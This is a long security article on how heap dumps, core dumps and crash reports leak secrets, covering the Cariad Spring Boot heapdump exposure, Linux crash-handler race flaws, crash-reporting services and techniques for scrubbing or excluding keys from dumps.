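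Volkswagen told customers that they did not need to act because the leak affected no sensitive information such as passwords or payment data. Steevens called this a straw man, because a record of someone's movements is more sensitive than a card number. He is right that the reassurance missed the point, since customers cannot replace a record of where their car was parked in 2023 the way they can replace a bank card.

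Cariad also said it had no indication that anyone except the CCC had reached the data, though its analysis was still under way when heise online reported this. That statement is only as reliable as the web server's logs. They can show who requested `/actuator/heapdump` and how many bytes the server sent, but only if the company recorded such requests and kept the records for the whole time the address was open.

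### Why disabling core dumps would have changed nothing

Core dump protections would not have prevented this leak, because they apply only to dumps that the kernel writes. The JVM creates a heap dump by reading its own memory and writing an ordinary file. A core file size limit of zero, the `coredump_filter` setting and `MADV_DONTDUMP` marks on memory regions therefore have no effect on it. Clearing the dumpable flag would not help either, because the JVM is reading its own memory.

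The JVM's `HeapDumpOnOutOfMemoryError` setting makes it write a heap dump when it runs out of memory. The setting is off by default and doesn't affect dumps that someone requests. Crash monitoring wouldn't have raised an alarm, because the server only paused while the JVM wrote the file and then continued working.

The controls that work for any sensitive web page are also effective here. Developers can leave Actuator out, keep the heap dump endpoint closed, put the management endpoints on a separate network port that the internet cannot reach, or have the server in front of the application reject every path that begins with `/actuator`.

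### Spring's defaults before and after the leak

Somebody at Cariad had most likely opened the heap dump address by changing a setting, although the speakers said Volkswagen had forgotten to deactivate it. According to Spring's *Security*, Spring Boot exposes only its health check over the web by default. The standard `/actuator` prefix dates from version 2, released in 2018, which also closed nearly all the other management addresses.

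A single configuration line can expose the heap dump. Spring's *50. Endpoints*, part of an older manual, shows how to expose every endpoint by setting `management.endpoints.web.exposure.include` to an asterisk, and suggests this for applications behind a firewall. A developer who only wants performance figures may copy that line and expose the heap dump too. If the application later moves out from behind the firewall, the setting stays in place.

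In Spring Boot 3.5, released in May 2025, an asterisk alone no longer opens the heap dump endpoint. According to the release notes, in a Korean translation by the blogger luvstudy, access to the heap dump is now set to `NONE` to make leaks through misconfiguration less likely. A developer who wants the endpoint has to expose it and separately set its access to `unrestricted`. The change doesn't protect applications on older versions, which companies often run for years.

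If Spring Security, an optional companion library, is present and the developers have written no rules of their own, Spring Boot requires a login for every management address except the health check. Once they write a rule set, even one for another part of the site, Spring Boot stops applying its own. A maintainer confirmed on GitHub (2024) that this is intended.

The default login has also failed. In April 2026, Spring's *Default security filter chain has no authorization rule with Actuator* (2026) reported a critical flaw in versions 4.0.0 to 4.0.5 that let anyone reach all the endpoints of certain applications. The flaw affected applications that relied on the default rules and included Actuator's configuration module without the separate health module. The advisory does not mention heap dumps, and the new access setting should have kept them closed unless a developer had opened them.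 If a developer had opened them in an affected application, they would have been exposed to anyone, as Cariad's was.

### How common the exposure still is

Nobody seems to have published a count of servers exposing heap dumps in 2025 or 2026, but there are individual cases and signs that attackers keep looking for them.

TeleMessage, a service that archives its customers' messages, left a heap dump address open until May 2025, and attackers used it that month, according to SecuriTricks' *CVE-2025-48927*. Zipkin, a tool for tracing requests through a company's systems, had a similar address up to version 3.5.1 (INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53602* (2025)). People who install Zipkin may not know that it contains Spring Boot. Both entries have a severity score of 5.3 out of 10, which the TeleMessage entry bases partly on a low impact on confidentiality. The Volkswagen case suggests that the score is too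 low, because it doesn't account for the systems that attackers can reach using the file's contents.

In July 2026 Johannes Ullrich of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, reported scans for the path `/admin-api/actuator/heapdump` (Ullrich, 2026, *Java Spring Boot "heapdump" scans*). The requests included "admin" as both the user name and the password. Whoever sent them expected some operators to have put the heap dump behind a password but kept the default.

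## Linux crash handlers that let users read privileged memory

A Linux core dump usually passes through a crash handler, which sets the permissions on the file. Fedora, Arch Linux, SUSE and recent versions of Red Hat Enterprise Linux use systemd-coredump. Ubuntu has its own handler, Apport, which also collects log files and package details into a report for developers. Between 2022 and 2025 researchers found flaws in both handlers that let ordinary users read the memory of programs running as root.

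### A decision the kernel leaves to the handler

The kernel sends the handler the memory of every process that crashes, whoever owns it. Developers need to read dumps of their own programs. But a user who starts `su`, the command for switching to another account, must not be able to read a dump of it, because `su` runs as root and loads password data from a file that only root may open. The kernel reports both crashes under the ID of the user who started the program, so the handler has to tell them apart, and a mistake lets that user read the memory of a root process.

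Linux lets users send signals, including those that cause a core dump, to the privileged programs they start. An attacker can therefore choose which privileged program crashes and when, without waiting for a fault.

systemd-coredump lets users read the dumps of their own programs, and its flaws were all errors in deciding which programs were theirs. Making every stored dump readable only by root would have prevented most of the leaks described below, but programmers on a shared machine would then have needed an administrator's help to debug their own software.

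### How users could read a dump of `su`

The flaw CVE-2022-4415 (its number in a public catalogue of flaws) became public in December 2022. Gerstner (2022), in *systemd-coredump*, traced it to a setting that was supposed to be safe. systemd sets `suid_dumpable` to 2, which reserves the dumps of privileged programs for root. But the kernel can apply that rule only to files it writes itself, and systemd-coredump, which writes its own dump files, ignored the setting. It used an access control list (extra permissions attached to a file) to give read access to whoever had started the program.

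Gerstner, a security engineer at the Linux company SUSE, wrote a short Python script that extracted root's password hash from a dump of `su`. A hash is a scrambled form of a password that can't be directly reversed, but someone who has it can test guesses on their own hardware, with no login system to slow them down or lock them out. Gerstner didn't consider this a simple way to become root, but thought a dedicated attacker could make it one.

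The similar command `sudo` resisted the attack because its developers had made it set its own core size limit to zero to prevent such attacks. For a piped dump, this protection depended on systemd-coredump respecting the limit.

He reproduced the flaw on openSUSE Tumbleweed, SUSE's enterprise distribution, Arch Linux, Debian and Fedora. He first wrote to the developers on 20 October 2022. They acknowledged a higher severity after he built a working demonstration in late November. Red Hat's *CVE-2022-4415* rates the flaw's severity 5.5 out of 10.

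The developers' fix made systemd-coredump check how the crashed program had started, using a file in `/proc` that records this. If the program's real and effective user IDs matched, its real and effective group IDs matched, and the kernel had not marked it as privileged, the user could read the dump. Otherwise only root could. The check was sound as long as the file belonged to the process that had crashed.

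### How the handlers came to check the wrong process

Linux identifies each process by a number, which it reuses after the process has gone. The kernel gave the crash handler systemd-coredump the number of the crashed process, and the handler used it to look up the process's details in `/proc`. But a user can kill a crashed process while the kernel is still sending its dump to the handler. If another of the user's processes received the same number before the handler looked, the handler applied the details of this new, unprivileged process to the memory of the old one. The user could then open the dump of a privileged program. The security company Qualys disclosed this flaw, CVE-2025-4598, and one other in *Local information disclosure in apport and systemd-coredump* in May 2025.

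The flaw is a race condition, and Oracle estimated that the attacker has a few milliseconds to make the swap. If the attacker kills the process too early, the kernel has not yet delivered the dump; if too late, the handler examines the right process and restricts the file to root.

Linux can assign about four million process IDs before it starts reusing them, and Qualys needed one to four minutes to get a particular ID reused. This delay gives little protection because Qualys went through most of the IDs before causing the crash, leaving only a few to use up during the race. An attacker who loses the race can also try again.

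Apport's developers had already added defences against this kind of attack. Qualys lists four earlier Apport flaws that relied on reusing a process ID, with catalogue entries from 2015 to 2021. In response, the developers had made Apport open the crashed process's `/proc` directory immediately and do all later reading through it. Apport also checked that the process had started before Apport did, and that its user and group still matched those of the process that crashed.

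The Apport flaw, CVE-2025-5054, arose because Apport looked for a container before it ran the checks. When a process in a container crashes, Apport can forward the dump to a socket inside the container, so that the container's own copy of Apport can handle it. An attacker who swapped in a process from their own container-like environment could therefore make Apport send them a privileged program's memory through the socket, where file permissions did not apply.

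According to Galland (2025), in *Apport local information disclosure vulnerability fixes available*, the attacker must also be able to create namespaces, the separate views of the system from which containers are built, with full administrative rights inside them. Ubuntu restricts this for ordinary users, but Qualys had already found three ways around the restriction and had started reading Apport's code to find a real flaw to use them on.

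Qualys later found that even when Apport compared starting times, the check gave no protection, because an attacker could replace the crashed process before Apport started.

### Password hashes and half of a host key

Qualys tested both races on `unix_chkpwd`, a privileged program that most distributions install to check passwords. The program reads `/etc/shadow`, which holds the password hashes of every account. Qualys recovered hashes through Apport on Ubuntu 24.04 and through systemd-coredump on Fedora 40 and 41. The Apport test nearly always produced some hashes and occasionally the whole file.

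The flaws affected many more systems than Qualys attacked. Its blog lists every Ubuntu release since 16.04 as vulnerable through Apport, and Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 and 10 as vulnerable through systemd-coredump. Debian was safe by default because it doesn't install a crash handler. Ubuntu systems had the systemd-coredump flaw only if an administrator had replaced Apport with systemd-coredump.

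While working on the races, Qualys noticed another weakness in systemd-coredump that needed no race. Many daemons (programs that run in the background) start as root, copy themselves, and switch the copy to the account of the user it will serve. The copy's memory can still contain what the original loaded as root, so the kernel resets its dumpable flag. But systemd-coredump didn't check that flag. It checked for set-user-ID programs instead, which these daemons were not. A user could crash the copy running under their account and read its core dump.

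Qualys tried this on `sshd`, which handles remote logins, on the `cron` scheduler, and on a part of systemd that manages login sessions. The dumps contained password hashes, other users' scheduled tasks, values that Linux programs use to make memory errors harder to exploit, and half of the server's private Ed25519 host key. Someone with the whole key can impersonate the server to people logging in.

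Half of the key is probably not enough for that. An Ed25519 key has 32 secret bytes, so if Qualys recovered 16 of them, 2¹²⁸ possibilities remain, too many for any computer to search. The algorithm also hashes the secret bytes before using them, so a partial key offers no mathematical shortcut. Qualys didn't say which half it had found, and it described its test program as trivial and open to improvement. The result is better evidence that host keys can get into these dumps than that an attacker could have used this one.

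All of these attacks need a local account or control of a program running on the machine. They matter most on shared systems, such as university servers, and as a way to turn a minor break-in into complete control. They would not let a user read the dump of a service that has run under a different ordinary account from the start, because users can't crash other people's processes.

### The argument over a score of 4.7

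Both race conditions received a medium severity score of 4.7. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-4598* attributes this to the difficulty of winning the race and the need for a local account. Galland, who works for Ubuntu's publisher Canonical, wrote that leaked password hashes have limited real-world impact.

Solar Designer, a security researcher at the Rocky Linux support company CIQ, argued for a severity score of up to 7.1 in *Local information disclosure in apport and systemd-coredump* (2025). He pointed out that the attack program, once written and tuned, works quickly and reliably on many systems, and that a technique of Vegard Nossum's had made the race quick to win. The attack on daemons was easier still. Changing only the difficulty rating would raise the score to 5.5, which is what Red Hat gave the 2022 flaw. The rest of his increase comes from not counting the attacker's account as an extra privilege,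 which he was unsure about, and from counting the exposure of other programs' data as a wider effect.

His point about difficulty is convincing. CIQ reports breaking into an unmodified Rocky Linux 9.6 in under five seconds and cracking weak passwords at once. CIQ sells a hardened version that it says blocks the attack, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger, but it published recordings of the attack as evidence. An attacker won't be able to guess a long random password from its hash, and on a server where people log in only with keys, the password hashes may be useless.

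The score mattered in practice because companies use such scores to decide what to fix first. Oracle released corrected packages on the day Qualys published. Red Hat's page at first listed version 9 as unaffected. According to CIQ, the flaw was still open in that version more than two months later, and Solar Designer suspected the low score was the cause. Tenable's *CVE-2025-4598* links to Red Hat updates numbered in both 2025 and 2026, and LinuxSecurity's *SUSE Systemd Moderate Security Update Related to CVE-2025-4598* (2026) records a SUSE fix in February 2026, almost nine months after publication.

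Canonical's May 2025 updates fixed at least one more flaw. Apport could create crash files with the wrong group as owner, so members of that group might be able to read them (GCVE, 2025). For two Ubuntu releases, the corrected versions listed in the GCVE record, published that December, are the same ones that fixed the race condition.

### Repairs in the handlers and the kernel

The quickest repair used an existing kernel feature. If an administrator or a distribution adds `%d` to `core_pattern`, the kernel passes the crashed process's dumpable flag to the handler as an argument. The corrected systemd-coredump gives a user access only if this value is exactly 1 and all the older checks succeed. Swapping the process no longer helps an attacker, because the value comes from the kernel rather than from a later search in `/proc`. The same change protects the daemons, because their flag is no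 longer 1 after they switch accounts.

A handler still needs other details about the crashed process, such as the path of its program, and could still collect them from the wrong process. Kernel developer Christian Brauner therefore added a second specifier, `%F`, while Qualys and the distributions were preparing their announcement. It gives the handler a process file descriptor, which refers to one particular process. The descriptor never refers to a later process that receives the same process ID, so the handler can detect that the original has been replaced.

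Linux 6.15.1 included this feature, and Brauner adapted it for six older series, back to version 5.4. He doubted that 4.x kernels had what the feature needed. Owners of televisions and other devices that run 4.x often can't replace the kernel, though another kernel developer remarked that these systems have so many unpatched flaws that this one hardly matters.

Brauner blamed the kernel's own interface for the repeated flaws. This is fair, because the kernel gave every handler a process ID, which can be reused, and left handler developers to discover why that was unsafe. His longer-term solution is the coredump socket, through which the kernel sends dumps to a server that is already running.

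The socket lets the server ask the kernel for a process file descriptor for the connecting process. According to Brauner's *coredump* (2025), the descriptor stays valid even if someone kills the crashing process during the dump. An administrator can also set `core_pipe_limit` to a nonzero value, which makes the kernel keep the process in place until the server has finished with it.

Brauner also suggested that a central server could pass each user's crashes to a separate server running with only that user's rights. A mistake in the code that handles one user's dumps would then expose only that user's memory. The central server would still have to recognise privileged programs and withhold their dumps, which systemd-coredump failed to do in 2022. The socket makes it much easier to identify the crashed process, but a programmer can still write the wrong rule about who may read its memory.

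Adoption seems slow. In July 2026, systemd's documentation still described the kernel starting systemd-coredump through `core_pattern`, the arrangement that Brauner wanted to replace.

Administrators who couldn't update their handlers could temporarily set `suid_dumpable` to 0. The kernel then writes no dump for set-user-ID programs or for root daemons that have switched accounts, so the handler receives no memory from them that it could leak. Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8 was safe by default because it already used this value. The setting also prevents anyone from using a dump to investigate a crash in those programs. This matters particularly to security teams, because a crash in `sshd` may be the only trace of a failed attack. Galland advised using the workaround only as a last resort and reversing it after the update.

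### When the dumpable flag itself failed

The repairs depend on the dumpable flag, which also keeps ordinary users from inspecting privileged processes while they run. Qualys' *CVE-2026-46333* (2026), published in May, describes a flaw in this second use. For a short period as a privileged process exited, the kernel allowed operations that the flag should have blocked. An attacker could copy the handles of the process's open files and read the files through them.

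Qualys obtained `/etc/shadow` this way on standard installations of Debian 13, Ubuntu 24.04 and 26.04, and Fedora 43 and 44. It also read the private SSH host keys on the Debian and Ubuntu systems, according to the full advisory (Openwall, 2026). The attack reached the key files themselves, whereas the 2025 dumps had yielded only half of one key. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-46333 (ssh-keysign-pwn) Linux kernel vulnerability mitigations* reports that the kernel's developers have fixed the flaw and a working exploit appeared soon after the announcement.

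This attack targets the same secrets through a different weakness. It does not use a core dump, so fixing or removing a crash handler does not stop it.

### Dumps from containers

Containers share the host's kernel, and `core_pattern` is a setting of that kernel, so a program in a container can usually read it but not change it. If the setting names a file, the kernel normally writes an ordinary program's dump inside the container, but if it names a handler, the handler receives the dump on the host.

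systemd-coredump can return such a dump to the container if the container runs a full copy of systemd and the administrator has enabled `CoredumpReceive=` for it. Most application containers don't run systemd. For these, Arch Linux's *systemd-coredump* describes a setting called `EnterNamespace=`, with which the host processes the dump using debugging information from inside the container. The setting is off by default "for security reasons". A likely concern is that a program on the host would be reading files that the container's owner controls.

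Neither setting keeps the dump from reaching the host. Brauner's socket doesn't either, because the kernel looks for it in the host's file system, and a server there has to forward the dump. People who rent containers therefore depend on the host's administrator to protect any dump of their programs' memory.

Kubernetes runs containers across many machines, called nodes, and replaces containers that fail. A core file stored inside a failed container disappears with it, so some operators collect dumps centrally. IBM's open-source `core-dump-handler`, for example, runs a privileged agent on every node and sets the node's `core_pattern` to send dumps to its own program. That program zips each dump with information about the container and its recent log, and the agent uploads the zip file to storage compatible with Amazon S3.

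The tool solves the engineers' problem, but it also puts the memory of programs from many containers in one place. Two teams whose containers can't read each other's files may have dumps in the same storage area, and anyone who can read that area can open both teams' dumps. The file permissions that systemd-coredump's developers spent three years correcting do not carry over to the uploaded copy. An operator can reduce the risk by giving the agent a credential that can add files but not read them, using separate storage for each team, and deleting dumps after a few days.

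A team can exclude its own program from crash collection by setting the program's core size limit to zero. As with `sudo`, this works only if the handler respects the limit.

Crash files can also endanger the people who open them. OSV's *CVE-2026-77113* (2026) describes a flaw in `apport-unpack`, which extracts the contents of Apport reports. Item names in a report could make the tool write outside the intended folder, so a forged report could overwrite any file belonging to the engineer who unpacked it.

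## Crash reporting services that receive minidumps

A server's core dump usually stays with the organisation that runs the server. But when a browser or office program crashes on a user's computer, its developers can investigate only if that computer sends them a file. Crash reporting services collect these files, often from millions of machines, so one company holds fragments of memory from many people's computers.

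### From the crash to the developer's screen

Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, maintains two crash-reporting libraries, Breakpad and the newer Crashpad. Developers build one of them into their application. Both write minidumps on Linux and macOS as well as Windows. Chromium's *Getting started with Breakpad* explains that Breakpad uses minidumps instead of core files because core files can be too large to send over a network, their format is poorly documented, and it is hard to make a Windows machine produce them.

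An application that uses Crashpad registers with a handler that runs as a separate process. A crashed program may have corrupted its own memory, so any code running inside it could fail too. On macOS the kernel notifies the handler of the crash. On Linux a routine in the crashing program sends the handler a message and waits. On Windows the crashing thread must notify the handler, so a fault that makes the thread's stack unusable produces no report.

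The handler suspends the crashed process and copies part of its state. According to Chromium's *Crashpad Overview Design* (2017), the copy generally includes a list of the loaded program files, the registers and stack of every thread, the command line, the environment variables, and some of the memory that the registers and stacks seem to refer to. The handler selects this memory by a rule of thumb because the full state is usually too large to upload. Developers can cap the amount of memory and specify extra address ranges to include. The handler then writes the minidump to a local folder and lets the operating system end the process.

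If uploads are on, the handler sends the file to the developer's server, along with the product name, the version and an identifier that is the same in every report from one installation. It sends at most one report an hour. Chromium once lifted this limit as an experiment and found that repeated crashes on one machine within a short time nearly always had the same cause.

The minidump contains addresses and raw bytes but no function names, so developers produce a symbol file for each version of the program and store it where the server can find it. The server reads the address of the instruction that failed, works back through the stack to find which function called which, and looks up each address in the symbol file. The result is a list such as "`copy_name`, called by `read_message`, called by `main`". The server groups crashes with similar lists, and developers browse the groups on a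 web page. According to Chromium, developers can also download the original minidump from Chrome's page.

The names in that list come from the developers' own files. The report contains user data because the server works out the calls from the stack's contents, which mix return addresses with the data the functions were handling. Crashpad's designers left this work to the server instead of doing it on the user's machine because the necessary data files are large and some bugs require close examination of the whole dump.

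### What stacks and full-memory dumps give away

The Chromium project warns that Crashpad may capture passwords, credit card details and anything else users have entrusted to the program. A function that checks a password normally has the password's address in a register or on its stack. Crashpad copies some of the memory at such addresses, so it can capture a password from the heap even though it leaves out most of the heap. An encryption function that builds its AES key schedule in a local variable puts the key itself on the stack. Stacks also hold data from earlier calls, because functions often reserve space that they don't fill.

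The environment variables deserve as much attention as the stacks. Cariad's server probably received its client secret through an environment variable. A crash report from a program set up the same way could contain the secret as readable text, whatever the program was doing when it failed.

A full-memory minidump also includes the entire heap, so it captures any key the program has in memory, even one not in use at the moment of the crash. A mail program's heap may hold the messages the user read that morning and the token that keeps the user logged in.

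### Reading reports on the way to the server

In December 2013 the German magazine *Der Spiegel* reported that a hacking unit of the US National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting Windows crash reports from internet traffic. *NSA Collects MS Windows Error Information* (Schneier, 2017) reprinted the passage. Staff entered an identifier for a target's computer, such as its network address, into a database and received an alert whenever the computer crashed and its user saw the prompt to report the problem. An internal presentation suggested that XKeyscore, the agency's tool for searching intercepted traffic, picked out the reports.

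The presentation called this a "neat way" to gain "passive access" to a machine. The unit learned from the reports about faults on the computer, which could help it choose a way to break in. *Der Spiegel* thought the method had little practical importance. Microsoft told CBS News (*Microsoft responds to report NSA snooped in Windows*) that it gave no government "direct or unfettered access" to customer data, but this did not address wiretapping, which doesn't require Microsoft's help.

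The security company Websense found that Windows Error Reporting, the part of Windows that sends crash reports, transmitted a computer's make, model, BIOS (startup software) version and applications without encryption (Dark Reading's *Windows Crash Reports Open To Hijacking*). An eavesdropper could also learn whether programs had their security updates, according to TechCentral.ie's *Unencrypted Windows crash reports a 'significant advantage' for hackers, spies* (2014).

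According to Microsoft's *The first stage of the WER protocol is not SSL encrypted*, Windows first sent basic details of the fault unencrypted, then sent any detailed information in a second, encrypted stage. If the dumps travelled in the second stage, as Microsoft's own account implies, an eavesdropper could learn which program had failed but could not read its memory without breaking the encryption. An update with files dated January 2014 encrypted the first stage on Windows 7, Windows Vista and Windows Server 2008.

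Encrypting a crash report in transit doesn't hide that a computer has contacted a crash server, and it doesn't protect the copy stored there. Schneier was more interested in the whole collection of reports, which could reveal unpatched flaws. A former Microsoft employee replied in a comment that the data was very helpful for finding such flaws. Anyone who breaks into a crash server can use the reports for the same purpose.

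Applications that run their own crash reporting can still send reports unencrypted. Crashpad allows this, though Chromium strongly recommends encryption. Because Crashpad sends the minidump and the basic details in the same request, an unencrypted upload would expose the minidump as well as the basic details.

### Consent and storage at three services

Windows Error Reporting sends reports to Microsoft. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, runs its own crash server, Socorro. Sentry sells crash reporting to other companies, whose developers build its library into their programs.

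| | Windows Error Reporting | Mozilla | Sentry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent from the user's machine | Details of the fault, and dumps with extra permission | Technical details, stack traces, memory fragments, and the page address if the user agrees | A minidump by default on Windows, Linux and macOS |
| Consent | A general setting for diagnostic data | Asked after each crash, unless the user has turned on automatic sending | Up to the application's developer |
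| Raw file | Storage period unclear | Kept for reprocessing, period unclear | Deleted after processing, or kept 30 or 90 days if the customer chooses |
| Who may open it | Unclear | A small number of Mozilla developers | The customer's staff, if the customer stores it |
| Scrubbing | An optional policy limits the kind of dump | The server drops some text fields | None on stored minidumps |

Microsoft does not collect crash dumps without additional permission, such as a user's choice to send optional diagnostic data (Microsoft's *Diagnostics, feedback, and privacy in Windows*). Once a user makes that choice, Windows may send full or heap memory dumps by default, according to a security benchmark in Tenable's *CIS MS Windows 10 Enterprise Level 1 v2.0.0.audit*. These dumps may include a copy of an open document, which the user may not have expected when agreeing to send "optional diagnostic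 data".

If an organisation turns on the Limit Dump Collection policy, Windows sends only kernel minidumps and small "triage" dumps of ordinary programs (Microsoft's *Windows Error Reporting and Windows diagnostics enablement guidance*). The benchmark recommends the policy on the ground that a company should send memory to a third party only when it needs to. It is harder to find out how long Microsoft keeps the dumps or which of its engineers can open them.

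Firefox does not send crash reports automatically by default. It asks the user after a crash, and an unsent report stays on the computer. Mozilla tells users that the memory fragments "might contain private information" (Mozilla's *Crash reports in Firefox for Desktop*). Users can choose not to include the address of the page they were visiting, but this only removes it from the report's address field. The minidump may still contain the last address, according to the same article.

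In a bug report that Mozilla has left open for several years, a user complains that the crash dialog misleads people into thinking the crash report contains nothing sensitive, and asks Mozilla to make the dump optional. The request seems reasonable, since a crash report without the dump would still include the software version and operating system, though these would rarely be enough to find the bug.

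Because of a programming error, some Firefox users also sent reports from crashed background tabs unknowingly and without their consent, from Firefox 52 until a fix in Firefox 59. Mozilla could not distinguish them from users who had chosen automatic sending, so it could not tell how many people were affected. It noted that the dumps contain the contents of the crashing tab, and it deleted data from its systems. Its server now rejects reports that show signs of such bugs.

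Mozilla treats everything in a report as protected until a review marks a field as public, according to its *Glossary*. An access request from around 2015, Mozilla's *crash-stats minidump access for nfroyd*, records that an engineer had to open dumps only when necessary, keep them on Mozilla's hardware and delete them within 30 days. A later rule forbids staff to share personal data with anyone outside the company, including partner organisations (Mozilla). These rules are sensible, but they depend on each engineer remembering to delete downloaded dumps.

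Sentry extracts the stack trace from a minidump and immediately discards the file, unless the customer turns on storage (Sentry). The customer can then limit how many dumps Sentry keeps for each bug, for example to the first five. Sentry says that it strips sensitive information from the processed report, but it does not scrub attachments, which include stored minidumps. BugSnag also deletes minidumps after processing and keeps items such as the error type and stack trace (BugSnag's *Automatically captured data*).

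Deleting the raw minidump early can make crashes harder to debug. When Mozilla finds that a symbol file was missing, it uploads the file and reprocesses the old dumps, which makes their stack traces readable. A service that has deleted its dumps must wait for the crash to happen again. The wait is short for a common fault, but when a fault occurs once a month on one customer's machine, the deleted dump may have been the only evidence. Engineers with the hardest bugs are therefore the most tempted to turn on dump storage.

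### What one leaked collection contained

The best measurement of what builds up in such a service is old. Satvat and Saxena (2018), in *Crashing Privacy*, studied 2,493,278 crash reports that a major browser, which they did not name, had gathered over six years. The publisher of the collection had tried to clean it by deleting the email and login fields and blanking parts of some network addresses, but left the rest mostly unchanged. It withdrew the collection after a report that it contained sensitive information.

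Satvat and Saxena searched two text fields, the address of the page open at the crash and the user's comment, for words such as "username=" and "my phone number", but did not examine memory.

| Found in the text fields | Number | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|
| Session and token identifiers | 21,298 | 117 reports |
| Email addresses | 9,139 | 273 reports |
| Passwords | 621 | 4,000 reports |

Some websites had put the user's name and password into the page address, so a browser that crashed during login recorded both. Users supplied other passwords themselves. One typed a user name and password into the comment box so that the developers could log in to the site and see the problem. Most of the email addresses, 7,731 by one count, also came from comments, so deleting the email field had not removed them. Mozilla stopped collecting its own email field in February 2021 (*What's new in Crash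 Stats*), but that would not stop users from typing an address elsewhere.

The counts are estimates. To protect the people in the data, Satvat and Saxena searched the records with queries instead of reading them, so some "passwords" may be sentences that only mention a password. They also missed secrets without a familiar label nearby, and they could not test whether a session identifier had still worked when the collection became public. The rates can't be applied to minidumps, whose contents differ, or to today's websites, which less often put passwords in web addresses. *Crashing Privacy* does show that hundreds of passwords can remain in a collection that a vendor has cleaned and judged fit to publish.

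### Why rules miss keys

Satvat and Saxena proposed a small program that cleans a crash report's text fields before the report leaves the user's machine. It searches for listed words, such as "password" or "token", and replaces the characters that follow with asterisks. In tests on 500 web addresses containing session identifiers and 500 comments containing passwords, it masked something in every one. It also damaged parts a developer might need in 40 of the 500 addresses, giving a readability rate of 92 per cent.

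The perfect score means less than it seems to, because the test records were already known to contain the secrets and the program looked for the kind of label that had been used to find them. The test therefore cannot show how many secrets have no label. The description of the masking is also inconsistent. The printed algorithm replaces the whole word after the label, but the text and examples mask only four characters. If four digits of a hexadecimal token are hidden, 65,536 (16⁴) possibilities remain, which a thief could try in minutes against a website that doesn't limit attempts.

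Comments caused more problems than addresses. The program could not distinguish a password from a sentence about one, so it removed letters from the middle of words in a harmless comment that a saved password "doesn't get through the website."

Memory is even harder to scrub because a raw key usually has no label beside it, so text rules miss it, as credential scanners do.

A scrubber could instead look for randomness, the method that Shamir and van Someren described for finding keys. A run of 32 random bytes contains about 30 distinct values, far more than the same length of memory addresses or ordinary text. A rule that blanked every such run would catch many whole keys, but it would also blank compressed and encrypted data that the engineer may need. It would also miss a key that the processor had split across registers, because eight random-looking bytes could as easily be a floating-point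 number or part of an identifier.

### Removing data before it leaves the machine

Breakpad's Linux code has an option, `sanitize_stacks`, that keeps only the stack data a developer is known to need and erases the rest. On a 64-bit machine, it goes through the copied stack eight bytes at a time. It keeps small integers and values that point into the program's code or the stack itself, and overwrites everything else. The server can still work out which function called which.

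A raw key hardly ever survives this filter. If the program has 128 megabytes of code, 2²⁷ of the 2⁶⁴ possible values fall inside it, so a random eight-byte piece of a key looks like a code address about once in 137 billion tries. The filter also removes the values of most variables, so developers will see that `copy_name` failed but may not see the name it was copying. The option covers only stacks, so a piece of a key in a register at the time of the crash can still leak.

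*Desensitization* (2020), a paper from the NDSS security conference, applies a similar idea to more of the memory. Its tool keeps data that seems related to the bug or to an attack and replaces the rest with zeros. The attack data matters because a crash may be the result of a failed break-in, and a vendor that erases too much will not recognise it. Long runs of zeros take up little space, so a cleaned report can be 50.5 per cent smaller than the original. The smaller report may still leak the token if a surviving fragment contains it.

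Scrash, which Broadwell, Harren and Sastry published in 2003, is one of a family of methods that keep sensitive memory out of a crash report from the start. The programmer marks the variables that hold secrets, and a tool works out which other variables can receive the same data. It then rebuilds the program so that all of them live in a separate area of memory, which the report omits. This works well for raw keys because nobody has to recognise a key by its appearance. But it needs the program's source code, and a single forgotten mark can let a secret through. When the bug is in the code that handles the secrets, developers also lose the values they want to inspect.

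*Better bug reporting with better privacy* (Castro, Costa and Martin, 2008) describes a system that sends developers a generated input in place of the user's own. The system works out which conditions an input must meet for the program to take the same path to the crash, then uses a solver to find a different input that meets them. If a mail program crashes on any attachment name longer than 255 characters, for example, the developers would receive a message whose attachment name is 256 arbitrary letters. This message crashes their copy in the same way but contains none of the user's text.

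The system also calculates how much information the substitute input reveals about the original, so the user can decide whether to send it. Some input leaks through the conditions. If the program compared a word with a fixed list before it crashed, the substitute must contain the same word. The user's machine has to replay and analyse the failure, which takes time. The method also does not suit every bug, since a crash that depends on the timing of two threads may not happen again when a developer opens the substitute file.

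Developers could also ask for fewer dumps. According to earlier work cited by Satvat and Saxena, browser makers mark about 90 per cent of submitted reports as duplicates and never process them. Mozilla accepts only 10 per cent of the reports from the ordinary Windows version of Firefox because it doesn't need them all, but the memory in a rejected report has already left the user's computer. A better order, suggested by the staged exchange in Windows Error Reporting, would be for the computer to send the program's name, version and place of failure first, and for the server to request a dump only if it has too few examples of that crash. Developers would still need dumps for new faults, and several for a fault with more than one cause.

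## How programs keep keys out of their own dumps

A program can also control what goes into its own dump before a crash handler or reporting service receives it. Scrash does this by rebuilding the program, but widely used software relies on operating system calls. OpenSSH's key agent disables dumps of its whole process, while the cryptographic libraries OpenSSL and libsodium exclude only the memory where they keep secrets.

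### Switching off dumps of the whole process

The remote login software OpenSSH includes `ssh-agent`, which holds a user's private keys in memory and signs login requests with them, so that the user types each passphrase only once. When the agent moves into the background, it sets both its soft and hard core size limits to zero, and an ordinary process cannot raise its hard limit again. It also clears its dumpable flag with the `prctl` system call.

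The kernel ignores the limit on dump size when it pipes the dump to a crash handler. According to the commit that introduced this exception, Linux kernel's *core_pattern*, the limit exists to protect file system space, which a pipe doesn't use.

A core size limit of one byte blocks more dumps than a limit of zero. The Linux kernel uses the one-byte limit to keep a pipe handler from dumping core, but the check in the kernel source applies to any process with that limit, so a program that set its own limit to 1 would produce no piped dump. It would produce no core file either, because the kernel writes one only if the limit allows at least a page.

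Relying on this would be unwise because the developers have changed the special value before. It was zero in Neil Horman's 2009 patch, reproduced in Launchpad's *Comment 3 for bug 498525*, so for a time a zero limit stopped piped dumps. The socket mode has no special value, so a limit of 1 has no effect there.

A core size limit above zero only shortens the dump. If an administrator turns on `core_sort_vma`, the kernel writes the smallest memory regions first, so a shortened dump is more likely to include a small region that a program has set aside for its keys.

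Clearing the dumpable flag gives much better protection than any size limit because it stops dumps to files, pipes and sockets. On most distributions, the flag is therefore what keeps `ssh-agent`'s keys out of dumps. OpenSSH's developers clear it mainly to stop other programs under the same account from attaching a debugger. The agent clears the flag even when running in the foreground, where it doesn't set the size limit to zero.

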